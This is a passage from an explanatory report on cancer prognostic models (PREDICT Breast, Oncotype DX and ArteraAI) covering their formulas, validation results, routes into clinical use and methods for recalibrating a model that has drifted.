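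By contrast, 82 percent of the studies reported which features mattered most and how they related to the outcome. Readers could therefore usually learn what seemed to drive a model, but could seldom run it. The sample is small enough that a single study changes each percentage by about two points.

The reviewers also used PROBAST, the predecessor of PROBAST+AI, and rated 89 percent of the studies at low overall risk of bias. That figure is too high, because PROBAST allows a low overall rating only if a study is at low risk in all four areas, and the reviewers rated fewer than half of the studies at low risk in all four.

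In larger reviews, O'Donnell and colleagues and Lillelund and colleagues also found that external validation and Brier scores corrected for censoring were uncommon. Based on the published evidence, most models in this literature could not meet the AJCC's criteria.

### Which requirements cost a readable model less

Sharing the full model is easier if it is a short formula. A Cox model needs only its weights, the definitions of its features and the baseline survival at the times of interest, all of which fit on a page. Researchers have to include the baseline, because without it a reader can rank patients but cannot calculate anyone's probability of survival. Sharing a neural network requires a file of weights, working code and the right versions of other software. Some black boxes also need patient records. SurvPFN, the pretrained model for survival data, takes the records of past patients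 as part of its input, so a hospital would have to share those records or run the predictions on its own computers.

A readable model also makes it easier to show doctors the key variables behind a prediction, as the FDA recommends, and to justify a study's sample size. A developer whose dataset includes 72 deaths can defend a Cox model with six features more easily than a network with millions of weights.

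Calibration, external validation and monitoring are the requirements that take the most work, and they take about as much for an interpretable model as for a black-box one. Checking predictions of ten-year survival requires patients followed for ten years, whether the model is a formula or a neural network. A readable formula can also go out of date, as version 2.2 of PREDICT did, so it needs monitoring too.

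Publishing a model can spread the work of testing it, because anyone with suitable records can run the test. Researchers in China, Sweden and the Netherlands have all compared versions of PREDICT on their own patients. Outside researchers could also test a neural network if its code and weights were open, but most of the 45 machine-learning studies gave others no way to run their models.

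## How prognostic tools have reached cancer clinics

Advocates of interpretable models often argue that doctors will not use a model they cannot understand. The tools already in use offer a rough test of this claim because they include a public formula, a commercial gene test and a deep network that analyzes tissue slides.

### PREDICT Breast

PREDICT runs on a free website and mostly needs information that breast clinics already record, such as age, tumour size, grade and the number of lymph nodes with cancer. It combines three Cox models for death from ER-positive breast cancer, ER-negative breast cancer and other causes. Grootes and colleagues published the weights. In the ER-positive model, for example, affected nodes add 0.672 × log(nodes + 1) to the score, so a woman with four has exp(0.672 × log 5), or about 2.9, times the hazard of a woman with none. If screening found the tumour,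 the hazard is multiplied by 0.73.

PREDICT estimates the benefit of each treatment by applying relative effects from clinical trials to the patient's predicted hazard. Suppose chemotherapy lowers the hazard of dying from breast cancer by 30 percent. Ignoring other causes of death, a woman with a ten-year risk of 10 percent gains 2.9 percentage points and a woman with a risk of 20 percent gains 5.5. Doctors in Cambridge would usually advise the first woman against chemotherapy and recommend it to the second. If PREDICT overstates a woman's risk, it also overstates her benefit, even when the trials measured the treatment's effect correctly.

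The first version of PREDICT, from 2010, used data on 5,232 women. It grouped tumour size and the number of affected lymph nodes into five bands each, so the predicted risk jumped when a tumour measured 20 millimetres instead of 19. The developers added HER2, a growth protein that some tumours overproduce, in 2012 and Ki-67, a marker of cell division, in 2014. In 2017 they replaced the bands with smooth curves. *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostication and treatment benefit prediction model*, which introduced that version, reports that the website had more than 20,000 visits in October 2016 and that PREDICT was the only breast cancer model available online that the American Joint Committee on Cancer had endorsed.

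Grootes and colleagues re-fitted the model in 2024 because survival had improved since the original patients were diagnosed, fewer than 1,000 of those patients had ER-negative disease, and earlier versions ignored deaths caused by chemotherapy and radiotherapy. The new version lowers the predicted hazard of dying from ER-positive breast cancer by about 5 percent for each later year of diagnosis. Its data end with women diagnosed in 2017, so they cannot show whether that trend has continued.

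PREDICT's errors in particular groups can be much larger than its average error in a country. The Dutch study, *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival*, divided 101,282 women into 36 groups. The table shows ten-year survival for all the women and for three of the groups.

| Group | Women | Observed | Version 2.2 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 101,282 | 76.8% | 75.2% | 78.7% |
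| ER-positive, HER2-negative, aged 50–75, stage I | 33,331 | 84.6% | 82.9% | 86.8% |
| ER-positive, HER2-negative, over 75, stage II | 4,068 | 33.8% | 42.6% | 46.0% |
| ER-negative, HER2-positive, aged 50–75, stage III | 509 | 64.6% | 37.9% | 44.6% |

The newer version was more accurate in most groups but less accurate for women over 75. Another validation study, *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer*, found the same problem. Part of the error in the Dutch study may come from missing data on smoking. Version 3.1 uses smoking status as an input, but the Dutch registry almost never recorded it, so the researchers entered everyone as a non-smoker.

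### Oncotype DX

Oncotype DX is a laboratory test for women with early, ER-positive, HER2-negative breast cancer. It measures the activity of 16 cancer-related genes in the tumour and five reference genes. Soonmyung Paik and colleagues published the formula in 2004. It combines 13 of the cancer genes into four groups and then calculates

u = 1.04 × proliferation + 0.47 × HER2 group − 0.34 × oestrogen group + 0.10 × invasion + 0.05 × CD68 − 0.08 × GSTM1 − 0.07 × BAG1

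The last three terms are single genes. The recurrence score is 20 × (u − 6.7), with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. One unit of gene activity corresponds to roughly a doubling of the gene's RNA. If all the proliferation genes double their activity, the score rises by about 21 points, whereas if all the oestrogen genes double theirs, it falls by about 7. Anyone can see from the weights that the score depends mainly on how fast the tumour's cells are dividing. But a doctor can't check an individual patient's score, because the usual report leaves out most of the gene measurements.

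Paik's group tested the score on stored tumour samples from 668 women in a completed trial of the hormone drug tamoxifen. Within ten years, the cancer had returned elsewhere in the body in about 7 percent of the women with low scores and 31 percent of those with high scores.

A later randomised trial, TAILORx, tested whether the score could guide treatment. It assigned women whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, and whose scores were between 11 and 25, to hormone therapy with or without chemotherapy. Joseph Sparano and colleagues reported the results for 6,711 women in 2018. After nine years, 83.3 percent of the women on hormone therapy alone were alive with no recurrence or new cancer, compared with 84.3 percent of those given both treatments. Most women in this range could therefore safely skip chemotherapy, though some aged 50 or younger with scores of 16 or more seemed to benefit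 from it.

No other model described here has such direct evidence for a treatment decision, but TAILORx did not compare the score with other ways of predicting risk. Grootes and colleagues cite evidence that gene-based scores do not significantly improve PREDICT 2.2's discrimination. In *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models*, Pilgram, Yang and colleagues (2026) write that gene tests have nevertheless become routine, including for women at low clinical risk, for whom guidelines do not recommend them. They add that the tests can be expensive and can delay treatment decisions.

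### ArteraAI

Artera, a Californian company, has two related products for prostate cancer. One is a laboratory test that combines images of biopsy slides with clinical data to predict long-term outcomes and whether hormone therapy will help, according to Medical Device Network. The other, ArteraAI Prostate, which the FDA authorised on 31 July 2025, bases its prediction only on the slide images. Laboratories can enter clinical data, which appear in the report but do not affect the prediction.

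Most of the published trial evidence concerns models that use both kinds of data. Andre Esteva and colleagues developed one in 2022 with data on 5,654 men from five randomised trials. In men left out of the training, its AUCs were 9 to 15 percent higher, in relative terms, than those of the standard clinical risk groups from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN). A 10 percent relative gain would raise an AUC from 0.70 to 0.77. The NCCN groups sort men into a few categories by tumour grade, stage and a blood test, so part of the gain may come from the slides and part from replacing coarse categories with a continuous score. A Cox model with the same clinical measurements would have been a harder test.

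In 2023, Daniel Spratt and colleagues tested a related model that predicts who benefits from hormone therapy. They used data from a randomised trial in which 1,594 men had radiotherapy with or without hormone therapy. Among the third of men predicted to benefit, hormone therapy cut the rate of distant metastasis (spread to other parts of the body) by about two thirds. It had no clear effect on the others. Because the trial was randomised, this is good evidence that the model can identify men who benefit, but the trial had ended long before, so no patient's treatment depended on the model.

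The evidence for the authorised device is more limited. The FDA reviewed a validation study of 886 patients at three American sites, in which the ten-year risk of distant metastasis was 3.3 percent in the low-risk category, 28.1 percent in the high-risk category and 8.1 percent overall. The FDA judged the benefit by comparing each category with the overall risk, which does not show how much the device improves on the NCCN groups. In the low-risk category, the risk was 9.0 percent for African American men and 2.9 percent for other men. Only 72 African American men took part, so the 9.0 percent figure is very uncertain, but a doctor would want to know whether "low risk" means the same for both groups.

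The FDA (2025) set conditions for this new type of device in its authorisation letter. The manufacturer must validate the device on independent data, report results for relevant patient groups and describe situations in which it may fail. The conditions do not require the device to show how it reached a prediction.

The FDA cleared a second slide-based tool, ArteraAI Breast, on 4 May 2026. It combines slides from breast surgery with age, tumour size and whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* reports results for 1,271 patients, 81 percent of them from one site.

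| Category | Patients | Metastasis within 5 years | Metastasis within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 827 | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| High risk | 444 | 8.7% | 16.6% |
| All | 1,271 | 3.6% | 7.6% |

According to the ten-year estimates, about 76 percent of patients who develop metastases are in the high-risk category, and about 68 percent of those who do not are in the low-risk category. A ranking with only these two levels has an AUC of about 0.72. The full score probably ranks patients somewhat better, but a Cox model using only age, tumour size and nodal status might do nearly as well, so these results do not show how much the slides add to those three variables.

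### Do clinicians refuse black boxes?

| Tool | Inputs | Can a doctor follow the calculation? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREDICT | Clinical record | Yes | Outcomes of patients in several countries |
| Oncotype DX | Activity of 21 genes | In principle, but reports omit most measurements | Randomised trial of a treatment decision |
| ArteraAI laboratory test | Slides and clinical data | No | Stored slides from completed randomised trials |
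| ArteraAI Prostate (FDA-authorised) | Slides | No | 886 patients at three sites |
| ArteraAI Breast | Slides and three clinical facts | No | 1,271 patients at three sites |

The NCCN included Artera's laboratory test, which uses a black-box model, in its prostate cancer guideline in 2024. Clinicians make up most of the panels that write those guidelines, so the test's inclusion shows that clinicians will sometimes accept a black box. It doesn't show how many oncologists order the test, or how many would prefer an interpretable one that predicted equally well. FDA authorisation is even weaker evidence of acceptance, because it permits a company to sell a device whether or not anyone uses it.

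Interpretability has not been enough for adoption either. Researchers had published many other interpretable breast cancer models when PREDICT was the only online model endorsed by the American Joint Committee on Cancer. The Oncotype DX formula is public, but doctors who order the test normally receive a score they cannot recalculate.

Trial evidence seems to explain more about why some tools have reached clinics. Oncotype DX and Artera's laboratory test both rely on randomised trials, though only TAILORx, a trial of Oncotype DX, used a test's result to decide which patients to randomise. Guidelines and payment also matter. Dutch guidelines recommend PREDICT, which is free, and Medicare has had a payment rate for Artera's laboratory test since 2024. These factors are hard to separate because strong trial results help a test enter guidelines, and insurers often pay for what guidelines recommend.

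Gene tests have become routine despite being less convenient than tools like PREDICT. A doctor can enter a patient's details into PREDICT during a consultation, whereas Oncotype DX requires sending tissue to a laboratory and waiting for the result. Artera's products use slides that pathologists have already prepared, but someone has to scan them, and the authorised devices work only with approved scanners.

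The obstacles oncologists emphasised in 2026 were also mostly about evidence. No AI tool was approved to determine how a patient with lung cancer should be treated, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (2026), a report on a conference session with three specialists. One of them, the oncologist Mihaela Aldea, said that doctors need to check whether a patient resembles the people whose data developers used to build a test. For tests that choose between treatments, she wanted evidence from randomised trials that the treatment effect differs by test result. All three agreed that the clinician remains responsible for the decision.

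In a podcast summarised in *Oncology's AI Adoption Hinges on Weighing Benefits vs Risks and Confronting Limitations* (Nunnery, 2026), the oncologist Matthew Kurian urged the NCCN and the American Society of Clinical Oncology to require prospective validation before doctors adopt AI tools. He also warned that doctors may rely on such tools too readily. The episode covered limits on access and reimbursement for Clairity Breast, an FDA-authorised tool that, like Mirai, estimates the risk of developing breast cancer from a mammogram. A few invited speakers may not represent doctors in general, partly because doctors who distrust black boxes may be less likely to speak about AI at conferences.

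Few studies of machine-learning models in cancer care have both validated a model externally and assessed its clinical usefulness. In a 2025 scoping review, Santos and Amorim-Lopes screened 4,023 abstracts and found 56 such studies, most of them retrospective. The assessments mainly compared models with clinicians or existing tools, or measured how clinicians performed with a model's help. Neither kind of assessment can show whether using a model improves patients' treatment or survival.

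### Repairing a model that has drifted

Any of these tools can become inaccurate as treatments improve or laboratories change their equipment. The simplest correction is to rescale the predicted hazards, which keeps patients in the same order of risk. PREDICT 2.2 predicted 2,040 deaths among the ER-positive women in the West Midlands, but 1,509 occurred, so a rough correction would multiply every hazard by 1,509/2,040, or 0.74. A predicted survival of 80 percent would become 0.80 to the power 0.74, or 85 percent. This method needs only predictions and outcomes, so it also works for black-box models.

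If a model has also become less accurate at ranking patients by risk, its weights need to change. Pilgram and colleagues re-estimated the 26 parameters of PREDICT 3, starting from the published values. They used data from MA.27, a trial of hormone drugs in 7,563 postmenopausal women, of whom 187 died of breast cancer within five years. They also trained a random survival forest and XGBoost from scratch, and combined both with the re-fitted PREDICT in a weighted average.

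The researchers tested the models on MA.27 patients held back from training, on 27,064 women in the American SEER registry and on 3,825 women from another trial, TEAM. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and observed five-year survival, followed by the AUC.

| Model | MA.27 | SEER | TEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREDICT 3, unchanged | 4.2; 0.738 | 3.9; 0.765 | 3.4; 0.701 |
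| PREDICT 3, re-fitted | 0.5; 0.799 | 1.0; 0.825 | 7.9; 0.707 |
| Random survival forest | 0.6; 0.763 | 2.0; 0.753 | 7.3; 0.648 |
| XGBoost | 4.3; 0.802 | 3.7; 0.759 | 6.1; 0.661 |
| Weighted average | 0.6; 0.775 | 1.8; 0.792 | 7.3; 0.678 |

The MA.27 figures cover only women with all the information PREDICT requires. About a quarter of the women in the test sets lacked some of it, so PREDICT could not give them a prediction, while the forest and XGBoost could. This makes those methods more practical for old records, though a doctor in a clinic can usually look up or measure what is missing. The researchers also had to guess some of PREDICT's inputs, such as HER2 status, which they inferred from each woman's treatment. PREDICT's predictions changed substantially when they varied those guesses, so it may make smaller errors in a clinic than it originally did in this test.

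Re-fitting worked well for the SEER patients, who resembled those in MA.27. The re-fitted PREDICT had the smallest gap and the highest AUC on these patients, so a readable model beat the black boxes on patients from outside the trial. But the comparison favoured PREDICT, because its starting values came from more than 35,000 women, while the forest and XGBoost had only 187 deaths to learn from.

The same re-fitting more than doubled PREDICT's error in TEAM. PREDICT had underestimated survival in MA.27, so re-fitting raised its survival predictions. But it already overestimated survival in TEAM, where the women had larger tumours and more often had cancer in their lymph nodes. Only 39 percent had no affected nodes, compared with 72 percent in MA.27. The forest and XGBoost also overestimated survival in TEAM. Pilgram and colleagues recommend validating models locally before clinical use, and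 recalibrating or retraining them where patients have a higher risk.

Oncotype DX's developers have not changed its weights, but researchers have changed how doctors use the score. The original categories defined low risk as a score below 18 and high risk as 31 or more, whereas TAILORx used 10 or less for low risk and 26 or more for high risk. Researchers can also update the recurrence risk for each score as they learn newer patients' outcomes.

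A similar fix could keep ArteraAI Breast up to date. Its report gives the metastasis rates observed in the validation study, whose patients were diagnosed between 2006 and 2019. If treatment improves, those rates will become too high even if the network still ranks patients correctly. Artera could then replace the rates without retraining the network.

Changes in equipment are harder to correct for. To test the breast tool's consistency, three laboratories each scanned slides from 50 tumours on five days. With one type of scanner, 47 tumours stayed in the same category every time. One tumour close to the cut-off was rated low risk on all five days at one laboratory and high risk on all five at another. PREDICT doesn't depend on scanners, but it does use tumour grade, which two pathologists can disagree about.

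A hospital can't correct Artera's network because the algorithm is fixed. The FDA-approved change plans for Artera's two devices let the company add only scanners and, for the breast tool, file formats. Any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness would require a new FDA submission. PREDICT's formula is published, so a hospital's statisticians can test a correction on local patients, but a hospital that puts its own version into use is responsible for validating it.
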